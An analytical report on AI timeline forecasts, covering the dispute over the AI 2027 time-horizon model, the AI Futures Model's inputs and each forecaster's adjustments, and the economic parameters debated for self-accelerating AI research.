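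The forecasters also dropped the argument about earlier releases and clarified how they had set the RE-Bench dates. They agreed that the second model joined its RE-Bench and time-horizon stages badly, and that it might be better without RE-Bench. They apologised for the graph, in which they later found a bug of their own, but they still think the graph's importance was exaggerated. It showed longer horizons for 2025 than a typical run of the model did, so they argue that plotting the real model would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for short timelines. That is a fair point about the direction of the error, but readers of the original graph were still comparing the data with a curve the model hadn't produced.

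Lifland had meanwhile revised the model in May, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. The biggest change made software progress harder to sustain as research accumulates, as in Davidson's model. That change alone delayed the median of the time-horizon model by 13 months. The revisions and the bug fix together moved Lifland's median for that model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

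### What they still dispute

The AI Futures Project kept the superexponential curve after the criticism, and by December 2025 it thought the 45% weight it had given the curve was too low. The AI Futures Model, which succeeded the supplement's model, uses the same formula with a median *d* of 0.92, although its dates are later overall.

The forecasters reply that the nanosecond test changes only the starting horizon when it should also change the doubling time. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is. If AI had only a 15-nanosecond horizon, it would be at a much earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. Going back 36 doublings raises the doubling time from 4.5 months to about 16 years, and the total wait from 45 months to more than 160 years.

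This defends the curve well, since it shows that the nanosecond result isn't a contradiction in the model. It defends the code less well, because a user can change the starting horizon there without changing the doubling time. The defence also implies that the forecast depends on *T* and *d*. Past data give some idea of *T*, but *d* rests almost entirely on argument.

The forecasters' main argument is that horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a sufficiently superhuman AI would probably have an infinite horizon and exponential growth never reaches infinity. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, so an AI has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length that humans can do. In his critique, titotal had rejected infinite horizons, taking the term to mean a task that would take a human forever. The disagreement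 is partly about the definition, and on METR's definition the forecasters have the better case.

But the argument shows only that growth speeds up eventually, not that this had begun by 2025 or that each doubling takes 10% less time. Lifland tested the formula by estimating intuitively how hard various jumps in task length would be, then calculating the *d* his estimates implied. Comparing jumps of hours with jumps of weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. So even he thinks a constant *d* produces too much acceleration early on and too little later. He kept it because he hadn't found a better formula that was as simple.

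In a comment under his post, titotal asked what would physically happen near the end of the curve. With the median inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company can't gather much new data or build many new chips in that time, and the model counts the help from AI researchers separately. Lifland's second argument is that very long tasks all rely on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at those skills improves at every long task at once. This would explain why the last doublings might need little extra skill, but not how a company would train and test several better models in five weeks.

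The two sides agree that the data can't settle the matter, and the AI Futures Project liked the six curves and said they would have suited its own blog. The two sides disagree about whether anyone should publish a forecast under those conditions. In titotal's view, a model needs either a strong theory or a good match with past data before people base decisions on it, and extra parameters make a poorly supported model worse. The AI Futures Project replies that people have to make decisions about the future of AI anyway, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to a difference in how closely the two sides expect a calculation to match the past, and finds titotal too strict in several places.

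### Why sliders would not have been enough

The supplement already let three parties compare inputs, but the comparison did not reveal the main dispute with titotal, which was about the formula for the curve. Lifland and Jurkovic both used that formula, with the same doubling time, the same *d* and nearly the same probabilities for the three shapes, while FutureSearch ran only the other model. A list of the three parties' differences would have pointed to the required horizon and the length of the gaps.

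A slider for the probability of superexponential growth would have helped a little. In his comment under the critique, Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out the superexponential curve but accepted everything else would still give more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. That estimate shows how much the forecast depends on the curve, but not whether the curve makes sense. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had ruled out the curve in almost exactly this way, by setting the probability to about zero in the code because the curve looked suspicious. The author hadn't noticed how strange the curve was or found many of the other problems.

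The nanosecond test is a partial exception, since it only changes an input. But a playground would probably not offer 15 nanoseconds as a starting horizon, and a visitor who moved the slider from 15 minutes to 5 would have seen only that it made little difference. Finding out why required writing down the equation. As for the other problems, titotal found the speedup bug by running the model backward in time and the unused RE-Bench fit by searching the code for it.

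Publishing a model's code only helps if somebody reads it, and larger models are harder to read. The May revision added equations for the research workforce and the accumulated stock of research, but the write-up didn't yet explain most of them, and titotal decided not to work through them. The speedup bug had been public for two months before he reported its effects, and he thought it was a badly chosen equation. Lifland recognised it as a mistake because he knew what he had meant to write.

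## The AI Futures Model, run with each author's own inputs

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the two models in the AI 2027 supplement with the AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo and Lifland each ran it with their own parameters and explained where their all-things-considered views differed from the results and why. Brendan Halstead, who had worked on the model with them, added his own inputs in August 2026. Readers can therefore see how much of the disagreement comes from the inputs and how much comes from each forecaster's adjustments to the results.

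### From coding to self-improvement

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding. At that point, the company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. The forecasters use METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an AC requires, then simulate how soon a company will have that much. The simulation includes possible slowdowns from shortages of chips, money or staff, and possible speedups from AI that helps with research.

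Automating the coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but someone still has to choose which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. The project calls this skill research taste. The model's next stage lasts until AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when AC arrives, and long if the company lacks the computing power to run all the experiments its AI coders can set up.

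In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help. Its progress accelerates if its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations, AI reaches superintelligence within months, meaning it is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In others, the acceleration fades and the company needs more chips to get there. The model uses the same equations throughout, and the stages only mark where different parts of them start to matter.

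### The inputs that move the date

By August 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, the three authors had these median estimates for research taste:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope: how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute | 3 | 2.3 | 2.69 |
| Value a top researcher gets from each experiment, relative to the median researcher | 4 | 4 | 4.35 |

Lifland had already raised his slope from 2.1 to 2.3, and the value in the other row from 3.7 to 4, after seeing results from an unpublished evaluation of research taste by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo left his slope at 3 because it was already higher than the others', so the gap between their slopes shrank by about a fifth.

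Research taste mainly affects what happens after AC. The AC date depends far more on the time-horizon inputs: how fast the horizon is doubling now, how much easier each doubling gets, and how long a horizon AC requires. The required horizon is very hard to estimate. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AC would require a horizon of 100 years. Those two horizons are just over 10 doublings apart, a factor of 1,200. At one doubling every four months, that difference moves the AC date by about three and a half years.

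Kokotajlo also tested exponential rather than superexponential growth in the horizon. With his other inputs unchanged, AC arrived five years later, in 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the pace since companies had begun scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), AC arrived in 2030, close to his original date.

The effect of the curve also depends on whose other inputs the model uses. The latest date in the range METR reported for this parameter was 2049, 15 years later than the date from Kokotajlo's exponential run. Kokotajlo also wasn't sure he should have kept his other inputs fixed, particularly the required horizon, because someone who believes in an exponential trend probably has a different idea of what horizon lengths mean.

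Like titotal, Kokotajlo didn't take the recent speedup as good evidence for the superexponential curve. Progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where theory doesn't predict a superexponential trend. He therefore leaned towards explaining the speedup as a temporary gain from reinforcement learning, which would fade once this kind of training used most of the available computation. He thought a slowdown within the next year or two was more likely than not.

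### The model's dates and the forecasters' own

These were the median AC dates in December 2025:

| | Model with own inputs | All-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | late 2029 |
| Lifland | late 2030 | mid-2032 |

The two forecasters' final dates are about two and a half years apart, but the dates the model produces from their inputs are only about one year apart. More than half of their disagreement therefore comes from the adjustment Lifland made after running the model. If he had adopted all of Kokotajlo's parameters and kept that adjustment, their final dates would still have been about a year and a half apart.

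Lifland made the adjustment mainly because he thought the model probably contained undiscovered mistakes. He had made the same kind of allowance for the AI 2027 models, and he now thought it had been right. He adjusted less than he otherwise would have because he and his colleagues had tested the new model more thoroughly. He also worried about running out of good training data. The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and he guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit. He made the late tail longer too, moving the date by which he was 90% confident of AC from 2062 to 2085.

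Kokotajlo had reasons to adjust in both directions. He felt that AC couldn't be more than five years away, given how much had happened in the previous five, and he had some private information that also pointed to an earlier date. But he thought it wise to err towards caution, and he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend. He kept the model's median and widened the range, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no artificial general intelligence in 2050.

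The two could investigate the data problem by adding an equation for it. Settling how far to adjust for unknown mistakes would be much harder. Lifland's earlier adjustment worked well, but that is one case, and the old model's faults happened to make its dates too early. An undiscovered fault in the new model could make its dates too late.

Both authors adjusted the model's forecast toward faster progress after AC. Lifland raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of AC from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips or speeds up the wider economy, which he thought could matter even within a year. It also doesn't account for companies with plenty of AI labour switching to research that needs less computation.

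### Five years from changing the model

The change of model made a larger difference than any of this. With Lifland's parameters at their medians, the time-horizon model of April 2025 had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. With his medians in the new model, the date was December 2031. (The superhuman coder is a somewhat stronger milestone than AC, so it comes later.) The project divides the five years as follows:

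| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mainly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's computation and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computation needed for experiments | 1 year |

More than half a year of the first row comes from the 80% time horizon growing more slowly than Lifland had expected. The second row arises because the old model didn't properly allow for ideas getting harder to find and overestimated the effect of the AI systems of the next few years. About half of that overestimate came from the speedup bug that titotal's critique exposed, and the rest came from optimistic interpolation between the present and the milestone.

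The third row shows a change in the projected growth of computation and staff, which is also an input. Changes to the equations therefore account for about three years of the shift, though the split between inputs and equations may depend on the order of the changes. The new model predicts superexponential growth at the median, so the project compared it with the superexponential version of the old model. The shift from the old exponential version, which gave September 2028, is only three and a quarter years.

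If two people had each used one of these models and then compared their parameter estimates, the differences would have explained about one year of the five-year disagreement. They would have needed to compare equations to find most of the rest. Otherwise, they might have attributed the disagreement to optimism about AI when a bug caused part of it.

The forecasters' own views moved less than the model's forecasts did. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030, so his earlier adjustment covered much of the correction. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that his shift was more like 2027 to 2029, because he and Lifland prefer different settings for various parameters.

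METR's simplified version makes more drastic changes, dropping time horizon, superexponential growth and research taste, but it still has AI automating 99% of AI research in about 2032. Steeper diminishing returns to software research and slower automation as AI improves delay this date most, and both effects generally have to be strong to push it past 2036. This suggests a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't depend on the contested curve. The support is limited, though, because METR took its projection of future computation largely from the AI Futures Model and based many parameters on guesses in other timeline models. METR also couldn't usefully test its model on past data, since AI had automated very little research before 2025.

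### Two forecasters, the same news

By April 2026, the slowdown that Kokotajlo had thought likely had not begun. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The December post had given Lifland's as mid-2032.) AI coding had progressed faster than the two expected. Time horizons kept growing quickly, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers they respected at AI companies also still predicted automated AI research even sooner than they did, which they counted as weak evidence for earlier dates.

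After the news, both forecasters moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, but they remained about two years apart. Faster progress was evidence for an earlier date under either set of inputs. Bringing the dates together would have required evidence that favoured one set over the other, such as a clear sign of how much AI coders help or which time horizon AC requires.

### Coding uplift as an anchor

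Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, but lacked the data. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build and to test on people. In August the project added uplift to the model as a second way to estimate the effective compute that AC requires, and revenue as a third.

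The project also published a simpler version of the uplift method with three parameters. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is the present uplift, *u*_AC is the uplift at AC and *D* is the doubling time, then

> wait = *D* × log₂[(*u*_AC − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, these inputs put AC in May 2028.

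Estimates of present uplift vary widely. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave estimates averaging 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whose judgment Kokotajlo trusts, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research labour, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. The table shows the wait from different starting points to the target of 20. The last column uses a faster doubling time that the project derived from Anthropic's surveys.

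| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Wait at 5 months per doubling | Wait at 3.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 (METR, low end) | 8.9 | 44 months | 31 months |
| 1.2 (METR, high end) | 6.6 | 33 months | 23 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 4.2 | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4 (Anthropic survey) | 2.7 | 13 months | 9 months |

This method's main advantage is that the choice of target hardly affects the forecast. The full AI Futures Model has an uplift of 32 at AC in the median case, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the forecast by only three and a half months. With time horizons, uncertainty about whether AC requires a horizon of one month or 100 years changed the forecast by three and a half years. The largest disagreement is now about how much AI helps programmers today, which researchers can measure, at least in principle.

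The doubling time has weaker support. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey was about Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They acknowledge that employees probably overestimate the benefit, but argue that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the bias has been growing. That is right if people exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same proportion each time. But the earlier figure was a median among people selected for heavy use of Claude Code, whereas the later one was a geometric mean. Part of the increase could therefore come from comparing different groups and averages.

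Kokotajlo settled on 5 months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt felt that the doubling time was longer than the surveys implied. Taking their judgment into account was sensible, but it makes his input look closer to Lifland's than it would if each had estimated it alone. The 44-month forecast in the top row also combines inputs that fit together poorly, because someone who trusts METR's 1.04 over the employees' impressions has little reason to use a doubling time based on those impressions.

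### How the anchors fit into the full model

In the full model, the forecaster enters the present uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates the capability level at which AI can do all coding tasks. With the time-horizon or revenue anchor, the forecaster sets that level directly by extending the trend to a chosen value. The uplift trend in the full model is nearly exponential at first and speeds up close to AC, because AI takes over the last tasks that required human programmers.

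The revenue anchor relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect slower revenue growth soon, and their median estimate of the current rate is fivefold to sevenfold a year. They also have to guess how much revenue the leading company will have when it reaches AC. At those growth rates, a tenfold difference between two guesses shifts the forecast date for AC by 14 to 17 months.

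Each author weights the three anchors and combines the results. They give uplift the most weight because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift AC implies than of what time horizon or revenue it implies. The anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, although he had supplied the guesses for all three. His final AC median is one month earlier than the model's.

Halstead adjusted the probabilities more. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He had two reasons to expect earlier dates. The research-taste evaluation suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 was already level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers, and he expected more investment in AI than in the model's projections, which nobody had updated since December.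 But he also saw a reason for later dates, because he thought progress might come to depend on how trustworthy AI is and how well it judges evidence, which might improve more slowly than its technical skill.

Halstead changed the simulation's results by hand for the period after AC. He capped the time each run could take to get from AC to AI that matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he drew the cap at random from two years, five years, ten years and no cap. He also gave each run a 25% chance of taking at least six months, in case research includes slow steps that the model leaves out. These adjustments effectively change the model's structure, so someone comparing only Halstead's parameters with Lifland's would miss them.

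Since the August update, all the authors' forecasts have also assumed that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary material had implied that their final views allowed for delays such as government intervention, but in practice they had hardly considered such delays, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Part of any earlier gap between two authors' final views could therefore have come from different assumptions about delays. As of early October, the AI Futures Project had not published another timelines update.

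### How fast reality is following *AI 2027*

The forecasters also compare events with the *AI 2027* story. In April 2026 they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, and in August they put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. The story reaches AC around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, AC would arrive 28 months after publication, around the end of July 2027.

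Kokotajlo noted that a pace of 60% would imply a date in early 2028, and he was struck by how well this agreed with the three anchors. But 60% is below the project's own range, which implies dates between about March and October 2027. The comparison with the story therefore gives an earlier date than the model.

Progress at less than 100% of AI 2027's pace can still be faster than its forecasters expected. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published. In April 2025, Lifland himself forecast a superhuman coder in 2030, while the story has one in March 2027, so he expected progress at 33–40% of the story's pace. Actual progress has been about twice as fast as he expected.

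The average combines very different measures. The story's largest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the forecasters chose. Public attention doesn't directly affect AI capabilities, and excluding it would make the estimated pace faster. The forecasters also called the section on mid-2026 more of a miss. In the story, China has by then merged its AI projects and prioritized acquiring chips, and the leading American company has secured itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. Neither seems to have happened, although China's six-month lag in the story was close to the measured seven months.

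Using the average to predict AC is riskier. Progress in the story speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, so stretching the whole timeline by a constant factor assumes that this acceleration will still happen, only somewhat later. The most direct measure of whether it is happening is how much AI speeds up software research. That measure is well behind most of the others, partly because the forecasters have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

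## Two parameters in the dispute over self-accelerating AI research

Some forecasters expect AI progress to keep speeding up once AI does all the research at an AI company, even if the company buys no more chips. Better software would let the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers, who would improve the software further. Others expect this loop to stall because new ideas still have to be tested in experiments, which use compute. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a probability of about 60% that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Erdil, who had the latest dates in *AI Timelines*, and his co-author Matthew Barnett doubt that the loop would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

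Much of this disagreement is about two parameters, the returns to software research and how well research labour can replace compute. Both describe how research works, and companies already do AI research, so one might expect data to settle their values.

### Returns to software research

The returns to software research, *r*, are the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. A doubling of software means that the same chips can do twice as much.

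Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers. If *r* is 2, the next doubling of software requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.4. The workforce is twice as large, so this takes 1.4/2, or about 70%, of the time the previous doubling took. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative research has to grow fourfold, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

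Economists usually write the same idea as a growth equation:

> growth rate of software = θ × *I*^λ / *S*^β

Here *I* is the current research input, *S* is the level of software and θ is a constant. If β is positive, improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The returns *r* equal λ/β. When AI does the research at fixed compute, *I* grows in proportion to *S*, so the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ−β). The growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is greater than 1.

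Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.2 and λ at 1, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, which is almost the same acceleration as in the AI 2027 supplement's superexponential curve. In its median settings, Forethought also sets *r* to 1.2 but allows much more for duplicated work and scarce compute, so each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the last.

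Software can't improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden place a ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs above the level at which AI takes over the research. In their model, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after one to three OOMs. Progress then continues but no longer accelerates. On this point their median case is closer to Erdil and Barnett's view than one would expect from the 60%.

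### How well labour replaces compute

The usual formula for combining compute and labour is

> *Y* = [*aK*^*p* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*p*]^(1/*p*)

where *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or AI), *Y* is the resulting research effort and *a* is the weight on compute. The parameter *p* measures how easily one input replaces the other, as ρ did for different tasks in Davidson's takeoff model. Many papers report the elasticity of substitution instead, which is σ = 1/(1 − *p*).

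If *p* is negative, *L*^*p* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort approaches a ceiling of *a*^(1/*p*) × *K*. If *a* is 0.5 and compute is fixed, adding labour can at most double effort when *p* is −1, or multiply it by 32 when *p* is −0.2. The table shows how effort grows from a starting point where *K*, *L* and *Y* are all 1.

| *p* | σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 900 | Unlimited labour |
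|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 30 | no ceiling |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 290 | no ceiling |

The 900 column matches the case Davidson and Houlden study, in which a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast.

Research could still accelerate dramatically under a ceiling. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson rounds the ceiling at −0.2 to a thirtyfold speedup. The ceiling also depends on *a*, the weight given to compute. Raising *a* from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling at −0.2 from 32 to less than 8.

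The two parameters also interact. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when growth becomes explosive at fixed compute. If *p* is positive, growth becomes explosive if *r* exceeds 1. If *p* is exactly 0, *r* has to exceed 1/(1 − *a*), which is 2 when compute and labour have equal weight. If *p* is negative, growth becomes explosive only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better, which they consider fairly implausible. Davidson and Houlden assume that *p* is 0 but include the penalty for fixed compute in their *r*, so their threshold is 1. Comparing one paper's value of *r* with the other's threshold could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether progress accelerates.

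### The estimates of *r*

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated *r* for five kinds of software. They had good data for only one, the chess program Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For each of the others, they had a single figure for average progress over several years, and they measured research input by counting the people who published in the field. They began with a wide distribution for *r*, with 90% of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it using the single progress figure.

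| Software | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Stockfish | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |

(The Stockfish interval is approximate and follows from a standard error of 0.15.)

Only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but the one with by far the most data is below 1. None of the estimates is about language models, and they don't all measure quite the same thing, since the input is the number of tests for chess and the number of authors for the other fields.

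The estimate depends as much on the method as on the data. A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input, which is reliable when both have grown steadily for a long time. For Stockfish, this gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, which implies strong acceleration. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full growth equation to the same data, with an allowance for random jumps, and got 0.825, which implies a slowdown.

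Davidson and Houlden started from the computer vision estimate and adjusted it for differences between that field and automated AI research:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve AI after its main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
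| Returns get worse by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel out. It would be about 0.8 without the adjustment for improvements after training, and about 2.1 without the adjustment for fixed hardware. The size of the hardware adjustment comes from a comparison with the study of image classifiers behind Cotra's error on algorithmic progress.

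Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, which they chose by dividing and multiplying 1.2 by three. It is not a statistical interval like those in the previous table. Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale puts about 60% of it above 1. They acknowledge the guesswork, and readers can enter their own values on a website. Two people may enter different values, such as 0.8 and 2.1, even if they agree about all the data on computer vision.

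### Two answers from the same company data

To estimate how well labour replaces compute, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies' purchases changed with prices. If a company can easily use compute instead of people, it should buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated σ in two ways.

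When they measured research compute in FLOP, they estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which corresponds to a *p* of about 0.6 and means there is no ceiling. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, the estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, so they read it as approximately zero, which would make extra labour useless without more experiments.

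The difference comes from prices. Each FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought many more of them, as they would if compute could replace people. But the largest models grew so quickly that a nearly full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies kept hiring.

More observations of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between these results. Even with the larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report to allow for uncertainty in their data, the 95% intervals don't overlap: they are roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. The disagreement is therefore about which quantity researchers need, FLOP or large experiments. Two people who enter 0.6 and a large negative number for *p* in a shared model may still agree about all 27 observations.

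The data also have problems. Whitfill and Wu had no measurements of research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong ratio wouldn't by itself bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the result for large experiments could then be badly wrong. Their assumption also puts training compute on both sides of that regression, so its very close fit is unimpressive.

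Even the result for FLOP depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling, though at 0.89 the ceiling is high.

### Why the past says little about automated research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that better analysis of existing data won't be enough. An automated summary posted under the piece shows why, using figures from one AI company. Software efficiency there grew at a rate of 1.1 a year, compute at 1.3 and research labour at 0.85 (in natural logarithms, where 1.1 means a threefold increase). Crediting all the progress to labour gives an *r* of about 1.3. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research, *r* is slightly below 1, and labour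 could contribute about a third of that at fixed compute.

All three results fit the same growth rates because labour and compute grew together. *Estimating Idea Production* reports a correlation of 0.974 between the number of researchers and the level of productivity in US data from 1948 to 2014. Because of this correlation, the 67 yearly data points are worth only about 3 uncorrelated ones for estimating λ and β separately. Data on AI companies have a similar problem and cover a much shorter period, since the companies' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

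The forecast also requires extrapolating far beyond the data, and the values of *p* that matter most to the dispute are nearly indistinguishable within the observed range. When labour doubles at fixed compute, effort rises by 40% if *p* is −0.2 and by 41% if it is 0, a difference that hardly any study could detect. When labour grows 900-fold, effort grows 10-fold if *p* is −0.2 and 30-fold if it is 0.

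One argument against strongly negative values of *p* is that the ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. This is good evidence against a *p* of −1 if FLOP are what researchers need. The evidence is weaker if they need large experiments, because the number of such experiments per researcher has changed much less.

Neither parameter covers the possibility that some algorithms help only in large training runs. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, asks whether the most valuable advances are of this kind. If they are, AI researchers working with fixed compute might find many good ideas that their company couldn't use. Cunningham and colleagues take the problem seriously but argue that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected ever larger runs, and would look for different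 ones if compute stopped growing.

### Asking researchers, and testing AI agents

One can at least ask researchers to imagine a large change. The AI 2027 team asked some of them how much slower their progress would be with a tenth of the compute, and they answered about 40%. In the formula with equal weights, even a *p* of 0.6 implies a slowdown of 54%. Taken literally, their answer means that labour replaces compute very well or that compute has a weight well below half.

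Davidson and Houlden cite another survey, in which five researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would be with 900 times as much research labour. Their estimates of the total imply software progress about 10 times as fast, while their separate estimates of the gains from different sources imply 28 times. If effort translates directly into speed, these match a *p* of about −0.2 and 0 respectively. The first value implies a ceiling and the second does not, so the same five people's answers support both conclusions, depending on whether they estimated the total or the separate gains.

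A better test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. Replacing some of the human labour with AI labour could reduce the cost. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. Their answers might give a rough idea of *a*, but at a factor of two, different values of *p* imply amounts of progress that are far too similar to tell apart. Measuring *p* would require changing the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of ten or more. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials but have not reported results.

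METR ran a related experiment using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve one of the most recent records.

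The agents found some cheap improvements early on, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, well before the returns to human labour did. This is evidence against treating another million AI researchers as equivalent to another million people, but it isn't a measurement of *r* or *p*. The agents stayed the same, whereas the dispute is about what happens when each improvement produces better agents, whose progress might level off later. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

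### A threshold that companies could check

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating *p* by asking what happens to a small improvement as it goes around the loop. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves the software. If a 1% improvement leads to more than another 1%, progress accelerates without more chips or people. The condition is

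> return to research × extra effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better software has the same effect. For AI research to accelerate itself, each additional point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

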